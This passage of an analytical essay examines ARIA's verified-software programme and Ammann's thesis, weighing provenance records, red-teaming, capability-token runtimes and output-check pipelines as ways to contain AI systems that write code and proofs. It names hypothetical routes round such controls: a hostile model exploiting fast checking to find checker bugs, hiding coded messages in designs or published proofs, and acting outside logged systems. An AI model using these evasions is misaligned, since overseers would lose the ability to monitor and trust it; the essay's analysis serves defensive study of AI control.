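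Ammann also wants a record of provenance, or where each part of a model or proof came from. The database would keep abandoned attempts as well as successful ones, and let agents work on separate copies before merging them. If one agent proves the tank safe for d ≥ 0 while another changes the model to allow d = −0.5, the database should flag the conflict between the proof and the new model when they merge their work, not just show that two lines of text differ.

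If an assistant deleted a rainy night's reading as a sensor fault, such a record would let an investigator see who deleted it, what reason they gave and which proofs relied on the cleaned data. The record wouldn't show whether the deletion was an honest mistake. It also wouldn't include what the assistant did outside the database, such as sending a message to another computer.

Monitoring during operation works as it did in the first thesis, and Ammann calls it "defense-in-depth". It covers the finished system's environment, not the AI that designed the system.

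### Containment as something to build

Version 2.0 does not require anyone to isolate the generator. One of Ammann's plans for the database would put the checker close to the language model, possibly on the same machine, so that agents can propose and check steps very quickly. Ammann doesn't mention sealing that machine, though a sealed computer holding only a model and a checker could isolate the model well. Faster checking would also give a hostile model more attempts per hour to find a bug.

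In the same month, ARIA made its strongest statement that AI need not be trusted. Its cybersecurity call, published on 20 May, said that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which is true of the search for proofs. ARIA also warned that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may leave out real ones, and that the trusted base may contain assumptions that fail in use. It therefore planned to hire an independent red team, a group paid to attack the verified products. In each eight-week cycle, the builders would work for six weeks, the red team would attack for one, and the builders would spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target.

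Red-teaming can expose the forged-address problem because the attackers don't have to stay within the specification, but it can't prove that no similar problem remains. It also tests only the product, not the AI that wrote it.

The call does include containment, as something teams might build and verify. One suggested project is a runtime, the software an AI agent runs in, that issues unforgeable tokens for particular files, tools and network connections. An agent with a token for the tank's records could read them and could pass a more limited token to a helper, perhaps for a single file, but it could not make itself a token for the password file. ARIA assumes an attacker may have taken control of the agent, and the aim is to limit what the agent can do whether or not it behaves well.

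Another suggested project would send everything an AI produces through a fixed series of checks before it could leave the system. The builders would have to prove that no output can bypass the checks. Moon and Varshney had to make a similar assumption, that the AI could act only through their framework. ARIA cautions that this proof would show only that every output gets checked, and that the checks themselves may be wrong. A filter that looks for dangerous instructions in engineering designs would examine every design but could still miss a message in a secret code.

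ARIA does not ask the teams to put their own generators inside such a system. It asks builders how they will use AI, how they will validate specifications and what remains in the trusted base, but not how they will confine the AI that writes the code and proofs. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written while the call was open, Ammann invited readers to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on".

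This is defensible for publicly available models, because many people already use them with few restrictions and a few more teams add little to the danger. The argument would be much weaker for a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. Publication lets outsiders check them, but it would deliver any message that a generator had hidden in them.

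In her letter, Ammann acknowledges that a proof can't make up for a faulty specification or a false assumption, and that it is still hard to get both right for real systems and at scale.

ARIA had planned to support three to six teams of builders, with £20 million for the whole call. By November 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million, and its programme page still linked to the May thesis as the current one. It also kept the competition open, with an autumn deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect. The funded projects range from protecting code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents. The containment work could one day produce a container for the AIs that write the proofs, although ARIA has not made this a goal of the programme.
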